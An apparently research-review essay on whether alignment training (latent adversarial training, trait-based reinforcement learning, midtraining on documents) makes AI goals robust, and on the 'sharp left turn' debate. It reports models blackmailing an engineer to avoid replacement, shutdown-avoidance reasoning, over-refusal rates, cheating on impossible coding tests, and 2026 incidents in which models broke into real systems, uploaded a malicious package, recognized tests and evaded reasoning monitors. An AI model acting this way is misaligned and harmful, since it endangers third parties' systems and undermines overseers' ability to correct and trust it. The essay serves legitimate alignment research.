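LAT can have smaller side effects than these. In tests by Chen and colleagues, targeted LAT lowered Llama 3's average score on three tests of ability, including GSM8K, only from 63.9 to 61.9. It raised refusals of harmless prompts that sound alarming from 5.6% to 21.5% on Qwen2.5, and from 1.2% to 4.7% on Mistral. The side effects were probably smaller partly because the training data included 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, separate from those in the test.

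A more varied adversary did even better on Qwen2.5, with a refusal rate of 12.5%. The model's ability score was 76.8, compared with 75.1 after targeted LAT and 79.4 originally. On Mistral, the more varied adversary made almost no difference to refusals. These figures bear on the model's goals because they show what it has learned to respond to. Training against an adversary that attacks only harmful requests doesn't train the model to distinguish preventing harm from avoiding the subject.

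### Rewarding good conduct in one field

Two OpenAI studies from 2026 tried to train models to behave well in general without perturbing activations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They generated difficult conversations in 12 fields, from medicine to creative writing, each with criteria for a good response. In one, a user planning a blog post asks whether a medical study the model cited earlier is real, and a good response withdraws the claim instead of defending it.

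These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the other 95% was the usual mix for reinforcement learning. A baseline model was trained on only the usual mix, with the same amount of computation. The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the trait-trained model did significantly worse on three.

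The most informative version used only conversations about health, and the resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. A model can't learn directly from conversations about medicine that it shouldn't rig a software test, so these results are much stronger evidence of carryover than refusing one more kind of harmful request would be.

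The researchers checked several other explanations:

- **The conversations alone.** They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven.
- **More refusals.** The trait-trained model did refuse more often, 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when the researchers kept only the cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.
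- **Recognizing tests.** A model might behave well only when it notices that someone is testing it. Sixteen of the tests used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. The average gain there was only 3.6 points, however, so recognizing tests may account for some of the larger gains elsewhere.

Training on traits also made the model more resistant to instructions to behave badly. When the researchers told each model to play a character who gives bad medical advice, the baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models improved by about the same amount when told to play a careful medical adviser, so the trait-trained model was still responding to instructions.

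Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice. Both models got worse at giving medical advice, but the trait-trained model's score on a general test of misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model from before any of this reinforcement learning. The score of the baseline with the usual training might have fallen just as little. They acknowledge that a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind may make existing good behavior harder to remove.

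Another result counts against a single underlying "goodness". The researchers compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests and found that a model's rank on one test only weakly predicted its rank on another, with an average correlation of 0.107. That correlation is higher than chance would produce, and a single factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation, but this leaves most of the variation unexplained. The trait training may have strengthened several loosely related tendencies, and honesty about evidence is an obvious candidate for the one that connects medicine with software tests.

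### Reading about aligned AI

The other study, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, tested whether training a model on documents about well-behaved AI makes it better behaved. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, that had finished its initial training on text. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems face a temptation and do the right thing. The documents included news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. They trained a second copy on documents in which the AI does the wrong thing, and gave a third copy neither set. All three copies then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

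The effect weakened as the tests became less like the documents. On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did best and the one trained on documents about misbehaving AI did worst, as expected. In conversations, these two models did similarly on five of seven tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI did best. On tasks where the models acted on their own, they did not differ significantly on average.

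OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the model more familiar with alignment failures, which could help it learn good behavior during later training. If so, knowledge of the subject carried over, and which side the documents took made little difference.

### Why did one carry over and the other fade?

Training on documents can also work, so the obvious explanation may not fully explain the difference. That explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards the model's own choices, while the documents only describe choices made by fictional systems. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic models on stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, the company's description of how Claude should think and behave. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a test where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid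 being replaced. In a separate experiment, improvements from the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

The training that followed the documents may better explain the difference than the documents themselves. OpenAI's models received no safety training, while Anthropic's received some examples of good conduct, and the reinforcement learning in the persistence test rewarded harmlessness. The amount of text doesn't seem to explain the difference, because one of Anthropic's experiments got a clear improvement from only 14 million tokens of stories. Including reasons doesn't seem to explain it either, at least by itself, since OpenAI's documents also discussed why the AI chose as it did.

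Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, provide direct evidence for this. They trained models on documents explaining the intended values, then on conversations showing those values. On tests similar to the blackmail scenario, the two steps together reduced bad conduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither step alone reduced it nearly as much. Documents may therefore have little effect on their own but change what a model learns from later examples.

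In a toy experiment from the same study, Li and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different documents, then on identical conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's attributed them to a liking for American things. After training, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

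The same examples of behavior led to different values, which supports part of the skeptics' case. But developers could influence which value a model learns by explaining the examples first, which gives optimists some support too.

The two companies' results also conflict less than they seem to, because blackmail, a main test in Anthropic's study, was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's documents about good AI did help. The absence of safety training is the most likely explanation for the difference in results. This is still a guess, because the studies differ in their models, documents, later training and tests, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

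### Training on decisions about goals

None of these methods asks the model to decide what its goals are. A proposal from January 2026, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, would do this directly. Developers currently train models mostly on conversations and limited tasks, and hope that the resulting behavior extends to much larger decisions. The proposal is to include those decisions in training, in three main forms:

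1. A user argues that the model must copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster.
2. Someone presents a strong argument that the model's real goal is different from the one in its instructions, and asks which goal it will now pursue.
3. The model realizes that it could influence people into running the world in a way that most of them would prefer, and must decide whether to do so.

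A program would generate many versions of each case, with different settings, lengths and amounts of time to reason. An adversary would look for the arguments most likely to draw the model away from the intended goal, and reinforcement learning would reward the model for keeping to it. These examples could be a small share of training, so the cost might be low.

This is adversarial training that uses arguments instead of edits to activations, and it addresses a failure that refusal training does not. Li and colleagues found that some models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify harmful actions. One model did this in 20% of cases with documents that only stated the rules, 12% with documents that added more detailed rules, and 2% with documents that explained the values behind the rules.

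The main difficulty is that the training may amount to lying to the model. Suppose developers train a system to seek power ruthlessly and reason very well, then finally train it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. The system might eventually notice that this conclusion doesn't fit the rest of its behavior and decide that it was mistaken about its goals. Real training is less extreme, but it also combines different aims, such as following instructions, keeping users engaged and solving hard problems. If these give the model conflicting goals, training it to state the right ones could hide the conflict without resolving it.

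The training could still help by making the model settle on the intended goal when the arguments for different goals are evenly balanced. But nobody seems to know what it would mean for a system as messy as a language model to have a "true goal", so it is hard to say whether the trained answer is true or a lie.

Anthropic's experience suggests that how developers train on such decisions matters a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations very similar to those in their tests, which reduced bad conduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, bad conduct fell to about 3%. The most efficient data consisted of conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the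 best result from 85 million tokens of temptations, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

Training a model directly on the feared decision can also hide the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on temptations like those in the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such temptations.

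### Telling a changed goal from a broader habit

Habits like "decline anything alarming" and "admit when the evidence is weak" are broad enough to cover thousands of requests that training never included. To show that a goal has changed, researchers need situations where the goal and the habit would lead to different behavior.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, offer a design for testing this. They showed models a user whose choices always paired a value, such as avoiding harm, with a superficial feature, such as formal language. They then put the value and the feature in separate options and asked the models which one the user would choose. On average, nine models followed the value only 30% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. The test measures what a model infers about someone else from examples in a prompt, not the model's own goals, but researchers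 could use the same design for training.

For example, researchers could have one copy of a model read documents that explain its refusals by a wish to protect people, and another copy read documents that explain them by a wish to protect the company from blame. Both copies would then get identical LAT on refusing harmful requests. Since both would turn down the same requests, the test would be a case where the two goals conflict, such as a user about to be hurt by a fault in the company's product. A copy that wants to protect people should warn the user without being asked, and try another way if the first is blocked. A copy that wants to protect the company should keep quiet. If both copies merely refuse more often, they have learned a habit of refusing rather than the goal behind it.

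The difference would also have to hold when the model is given a different role. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, their models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". If good conduct depends on a name, it is part of a character that the model may not always play.

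To find out what LAT itself contributes, researchers would need two more copies that read the same documents and learned the same refusals without an adversary. They could then attack all four copies by editing their activations and by giving them arguments for abandoning their goals. The results would support the optimists if, under attack and in situations unlike any in training, the copies trained with LAT kept acting on their two different goals while the copies trained without it gave theirs up.

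## Would goals made robust this way survive a rapid gain in capability?

In most experiments so far, the model was about as capable when researchers tested it as when they trained it. Goal robustness also requires the model to keep the intended goal as it becomes more capable. Soares expects that it won't. He predicts that at some point an AI system will start to generalize well enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, without specific training for its most impressive feats, and that its alignment will prove shallow at the same time.

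### Why abilities might carry over when goals don't

The argument starts from the fact that forming accurate beliefs and thinking ahead help a system with tasks as different as playing a game, fixing a program and planning a delivery route. Training on almost any mixture of hard tasks therefore pushes a system toward the same general skills. Soares calls this an attractor well, a place that many different starting points lead to.

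A good planner can serve almost any goal, and Soares sees no comparably strong pull toward the goal its developers intended. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument, which is that training can correct false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, while a goal that fits the training cases but goes wrong elsewhere produces no such failures.

A gain in capability may also undo earlier training. Most goals are easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so a system that plans well will usually have a reason to avoid being shut down. If it accepts shutdown only out of a trained habit, that habit conflicts with its plans. Soares compares such habits to isolated errors in arithmetic, which disappear once someone learns the general rules.

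He illustrates this with an imaginary company that trains a system in many simulated worlds. The system learns to pursue an objective described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, to avoid stripping the landscape for resources, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities grow rapidly. Its training against wishful thinking holds up, because seeing the world accurately helps with any goal, but its training to accept shutdown fails.

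If this is right, a model that had learned from adversarial training to see through misleading inputs would keep that skill after a rapid gain in capability. Training might also have taught it never to deceive its overseer, but it would keep that restraint only if the restraint were part of its goals.

Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left many descendants. It worked through hunger and sexual desire because those ancestors couldn't have understood the idea of genetic fitness. People can now understand that idea, but they still use contraception.

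### Two objections to exposing bad behavior

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, a July 2022 post, Soares applies this argument to a plan that closely resembles relaxed adversarial training. Under the plan, developers train a second system alongside the model to report what the model knows, including whether it has started to consider deception. An adversary uses those reports to bring out the bad behavior so that gradient descent can correct it. Soares associates the plan with Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, but warns that the post's versions of people's plans are imaginary and may misrepresent them.

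Soares's first objection is that the gains in ability may not come from gradient descent. Humanity's technical knowledge built up in its culture, with little change in its genes. An AI system might similarly improve without any change to its weights, by keeping notes, gathering information or working out better ways to think. Developers who then discovered bad behavior might have no quick or easy way to train it away. Soares gives much the same answer to the suggestion that each training step makes a system slightly more capable and slightly better behaved. He expects many of the gains to come from elsewhere, without improving the system's goals.

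The second objection is that the system may develop concepts that the tools for reading its concepts can't interpret. Soares imagines someone scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scans become good enough to show what an animal is seeing. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the same tools reveal little about what it is thinking.

The reporting system could perhaps keep pace, but Soares thinks developers would then face the same problem with that system. To decode such an unfamiliar mind, it would have to be very capable, perhaps capable enough to go through a sharp left turn of its own, and developers would need some way to keep its reports honest. Hubinger's recursion problem, in which a model helps to oversee itself, has the same structure.

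How much these objections matter depends on the speed and source of the gain. If ability grows slowly through ordinary training, developers can keep updating the model and their tools. Soares thinks the plan assumes this kind of growth.

### LAT before, during and after the gain

LAT is most likely to work before a rapid gain in capability, while a model is still forming its goals, which is why Jermyn wanted it to start early. If it helps the model settle on the intended goal, later gains would serve that goal. But the evolution analogy suggests that LAT can also start too early. Training can't give a model a goal it can't represent, so LAT on a very simple model might produce only habits that happen to suit the goal.

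Current language models are in a better position than early humans were because they already have detailed representations of what people want. A reader of Byrnes's review argued that behavior governed by concepts should generalize further than behavior governed by simple sensations such as sweetness or pain. LAT acts on the activations that carry those concepts, so it might make behavior depend on them. Trait training has a similar aim. It is still uncertain whether either method connects the concepts to the model's choices or only to its answers.

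What happens during the gain depends on whether it changes the weights. Suppose it doesn't, and the model becomes more capable by building up notes and ideas as it works. The protection from LAT extends to new inputs whose activations are close to those of training inputs. The network that computes the activations stays the same, but its inputs become less and less like those in training. A thousand pages of the system's own discoveries might still produce activations close to those from training, but this isn't guaranteed, and the adversary is no longer running.

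If the gain does come from further training, that training changes the network that LAT protected. The changed network may keep the protection, but in the PEARL experiments, unrelated training roughly doubled the rate of a suppressed behavior.

Developers could keep LAT running throughout such training. LAT would then have an advantage over the plan that Soares criticizes, because its adversary uses only the loss and doesn't require anyone to understand the model's concepts. The second objection is therefore weaker against LAT than against a method that relies on reading the model.

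The argument still has some force, because developers choose the layers, the perturbation budget and the examples of bad behavior using what they know about the old model. If typical activations tripled in size and the budget stayed the same, the adversary's edits would be only a third as large relative to the activations. A list of bad responses written for the old model also wouldn't include a scheme that only the new one could devise.

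A method that reuses a particular direction in the activations, such as the one for "I am deployed", is more exposed. As an illustration, suppose the adversary makes an edit of size 2 along the old direction, and further training has rotated the model's representation by an angle $\phi$. The part of the edit that still acts on the representation is

$$2\cos\phi.$$

At 60 degrees the effect is 1, half the original, and at 80 degrees it is about 0.35. If developers noticed that the old direction had stopped working, they could run the adversary's search again to find the new one.

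After a rapid gain in capability, the adversary has to keep pace with a much more capable model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect adversaries to improve along with the models they train, but they didn't test this in their maze experiments. In LAT, this improvement is partly automatic, because the adversary works through the model's own network and so has access to whatever skills the model has acquired.

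Finding the failure isn't enough, because someone also has to recognize the response as bad. A highly capable system might do harm in ways its judges wouldn't notice. Developers could use another advanced model as the judge or the adversary, but this brings back the problem of keeping the overseeing system honest. Jermyn wanted the Surgeon to be simple partly to avoid this problem.

A system that can invent things also creates situations that no adversary could use during training. The minimax regret theorem applies to every distribution over a given set of levels, but not to levels outside that set. A new technology, or a new way to persuade people, could be such a level.

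### A model that protects its own goals

If training can't be relied on during the gain in capability, perhaps the model can preserve its own goals. Victoria Krakovna and coauthors describe a plan in which developers find a model with beneficial goals before any sharp left turn. The model then preserves those goals through the turn, with some human help.

The model should have beneficial goals before it gains situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and how its training works. A model that gained this awareness while it had the wrong goals could become deceptive. A model with both the right goals and situational awareness has a reason to protect those goals, because a later version of itself with different goals would act against its current ones. If it foresaw that a new way of thinking would change its goals, it could avoid thinking that way.

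This plan has an advantage against Soares's objections because it could still work if tools for reading the model failed during the turn, as long as the model was trustworthy beforehand. LAT would belong to the first step, where it might help produce the right goal or expose a wrong one.

The second step requires the model to be able to think about its own goals before its other abilities improve rapidly. If all these abilities arrive together, it will be too late for this step. Krakovna and coauthors think that some ability to reflect on goals will probably come first, since predicting how one's goals might change is easier than achieving them. They also consider humans, who kept caring about relationships and status after they developed language and writing. But this may be because those values remained useful rather than because anyone set out to preserve them.

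A commenter raised a different objection, that the main danger is a change in behavior rather than a change of goals. The system could keep its old goals but stop doing what people want, because that only looked like the best way to achieve those goals while the system had few options.

The CoinRun agent shows how this could happen. It kept pursuing the wrong goal, "go right", after the researchers moved the coin. If it had also been able to preserve its goals, it would have been harder to correct. The same would be true of a model that LAT had left with a proxy goal, so the plan makes mistakes in the first step more serious.

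One of the plan's proponents replied that carrying a goal over correctly is part of preserving it. When its understanding of the world changed, the proponent argued, a model that wanted to help people would ask them what they meant. The proponent agreed that much depends on the model having beneficial goals before the turn. The reply seems right for a model whose goal includes deferring to people about what the goal means, but it doesn't help with a model that has a more specific goal that only resembled helpfulness in training.

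### Is human evolution a good guide?

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that humans' rapid gain in capability had a cause that AI development lacks. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Culture let humans pass on some of what they had learned, which made progress much faster.

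Pope estimates the size of this effect. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about

$$2\times 60\times 60\times 24\times 365\times 20 \approx 1.26\text{ billion}$$

updates in the time that evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives in the culture, culture moves more than 100,000 times as fast as evolution. The sudden gain came from learning that had previously gone to waste.

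Developers don't train AI systems this way. They put most of their computation into training one large model, so there is no untapped reserve of computation a billion times larger. Pope says that to repeat the human case, developers would have to build a learning process whose objective left out human values, give it about a billion times as much computation as the process that trains it, and let it run unsupervised.

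He doesn't rule out a rapid gain from other causes, such as AI systems speeding up AI research or seeking out and refining their own training data. The first is no longer hypothetical. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

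Pope expects alignment methods to survive both kinds of gain reasonably well. He lists eight alignment methods, such as training on human feedback, and eleven advances in capability, such as better optimizers and more efficient use of data. He doesn't expect any of the advances to badly disrupt any of the methods, although some methods would need adjustment. He considers self-refined data riskier, because models get their values much more from data than from the design of the network.

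Methods that depend on the details of a model's internal structure are one major exception, because tools made for reading one type of network may not work on another. LAT is an intermediate case. It uses internal activations but doesn't need anyone to interpret them, so a new type of network might require only new choices of layer and budget. Pope recommends applying a capability advance and checking directly whether the alignment method becomes less effective.

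The 88 predictions are about whether developers can apply a method successfully to their next model. Soares is worried about a single system that becomes much more capable after training has given it a goal, possibly while nobody is training it. Even if all the predictions are correct, they don't address his worry, because a method could work on every new model and still fail to preserve any model's goals through such a gain.

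### Does alignment generalize further than ability?

Steven Byrnes (*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, 2025) agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope's explanation of human progress, that people pass on ideas, is incomplete. People also select the ideas that make sense and keep building on them. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data.

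A system with all of these abilities would keep moving further from the conditions of its training, because each discovery it made would give it new options and new ways to understand its situation. Byrnes argues that its abilities would carry over, because methods for finding the truth work in any orderly world, but that nothing similar ensures its goals would.

In early 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available models didn't have this combination to any significant degree. He noted that AI could already improve at mathematics using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. But such progress doesn't answer his question about fields where no program can check the answer, such as law, military strategy or deciding how to deploy an AI system safely.

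To replace the evolution analogy, Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev who builds humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to spread their genes, so she gives them a taste for sweet food, a dislike of pain and an interest in exploring. She tests the design in Africa, and it works. When she returns today, she finds people drinking cola, exploring imaginary worlds in video games and taking drugs to reduce the appetite she gave them. People still have these drives, but the drives now lead to behavior that her tests didn't reveal.

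The opposing view is that alignment generalizes *further* than ability. People usually find it easier to know what they want than to work out how to get it. For example, most people don't know how to make a dangerous virus but firmly believe that nobody should make one. If developers can teach an AI system human preferences at all, they can teach it preferences about things that neither they nor the system can yet do.

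Byrnes thinks the real disagreement is about whether the system's motivation would hold as its ideas and options kept changing. He considers three reasons for optimism and doubts each of them:

1. People could stay involved in every discovery and update their instructions as they go. This is how people mostly used AI when Byrnes was writing, but he expects them to build systems that work alone. That has already begun to happen. In the security tests described below, Anthropic's models worked for between 10 and 34 hours without a person taking a turn.
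2. The system could use its new abilities only for the task it was given, and leave its own motives alone. Soares thinks that learning to reason better leads a system to think about its own thinking, and then to reinterpret its aims. Byrnes isn't sure, and regards this step as neither safe by default nor hopeless.
3. Developers could do better than Ev, because they can look inside the system, supervise it and try to make the intended goal explicit. But the goal would then have to hold through one change of understanding after another, and there is no historical example to show how that would go.

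LAT is mainly a way to pursue the third option. It lets developers test how a motive responds to altered internal states before the system reaches them naturally, which Ev couldn't do. But an edit within a fixed budget is a small change compared with the discovery of a new technology. Byrnes leans pessimistic, while several readers of the review were more hopeful. One argued that abilities will probably grow gradually, so developers can learn from each model and add what was missing before training the next.

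### Intrusions by Anthropic's models

No frontier model is known to have gone through a sharp left turn, so the evidence from 2026 is indirect. It shows how very capable systems behave in situations their developers did not anticipate.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The model's task in these tests was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. After finding these incidents, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

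In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it mostly described its surroundings as a simulation.

Mythos 5 was capable of recognizing evidence that came from real systems, but it rarely did so during the incident. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence in only about 1% of its steps.

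The researchers then reran parts of the incident with changes. When the model was about to commit to the upload, stronger signs of reality made it acknowledge more often that the target might be real (88% of the time, up from about 11%), but its actions barely changed. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of the reruns.

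Reminders of which systems were part of the exercise had an effect, but it faded quickly:

| Model turns since the reminder | Share of reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

This pattern looks like a small version of what Soares describes. The model's skills carried over from the exercise to the real internet, but it put the task ahead of restraint. The fading reminders also show that a model's own recent activity can weaken a constraint even when its weights don't change, and training can't correct that kind of weakening as it happens.

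But the incident didn't involve a gain in ability, and the model didn't appear to acquire a new goal. Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning, and no evidence of attempts to evade oversight or of goals beyond the assigned task. The model's behavioral goal was to complete the exercise, but its internal goal remains unclear. A model that cares about avoiding harm but reasons badly under pressure could act the same way as one that cares only about finishing. The interpretability evidence was too weak to show which kind of model this was.

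In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it. It was much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that the attack wasn't allowed. In a further incident, an internal research model stopped once it realized that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most reruns.

Some of the evidence favors the optimists. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. More alignment training also reduced biased reasoning on a test that wasn't part of the training. Ability and good behavior can therefore improve together for a while, though the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

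The assessment also bears on how to judge a more capable model's behavior. One type of monitor reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. An adversary that relied on this monitor to recognize failures would also have missed the incident.

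### Models that recognize tests

OpenAI built a test in response to a similar incident, in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test measures how often a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did.

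This is a large improvement, but it may not reflect a change in what the model pursues. OpenAI cautioned in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and advised reading the result alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to Bensinger's *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (2026), OpenAI also reported that Astra was more likely to conceal or disguise its reasoning. At the launch, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment".

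GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

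Mowshowitz takes the similar alignment scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. That is plausible but hard to verify. One would also expect similar scores if the model's goals had stayed the same while its abilities grew.

A model with any goal might learn to recognize tests. A model with the goal of helping people could notice that a scenario is artificial and still behave as it would in a real one. The finding therefore doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is deceptive, but it does reduce what the model's good behavior in tests can prove. In the calculation, Hubinger counted a clean record in training as evidence about later use only if the model couldn't tell training from later use, and that assumption is becoming less realistic.

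LAT could in principle help by editing the activations that represent being tested. This would have to work on models that recognize tests without saying so, and whose representation of a test may change between versions.

None of this evidence would do much to change Soares's mind, since he expects models to keep improving on alignment tests until the sharp left turn comes. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his view, as could seeing systems pass certain levels of ability without the turn happening, though he can't say in advance which levels. He admits that this is inconvenient, because people who doubt him now may go on doubting until it is too late. If good behavior before the turn is weak evidence that a goal will last, the bad behavior in the incidents of 2026 is also weak evidence that the turn is coming.
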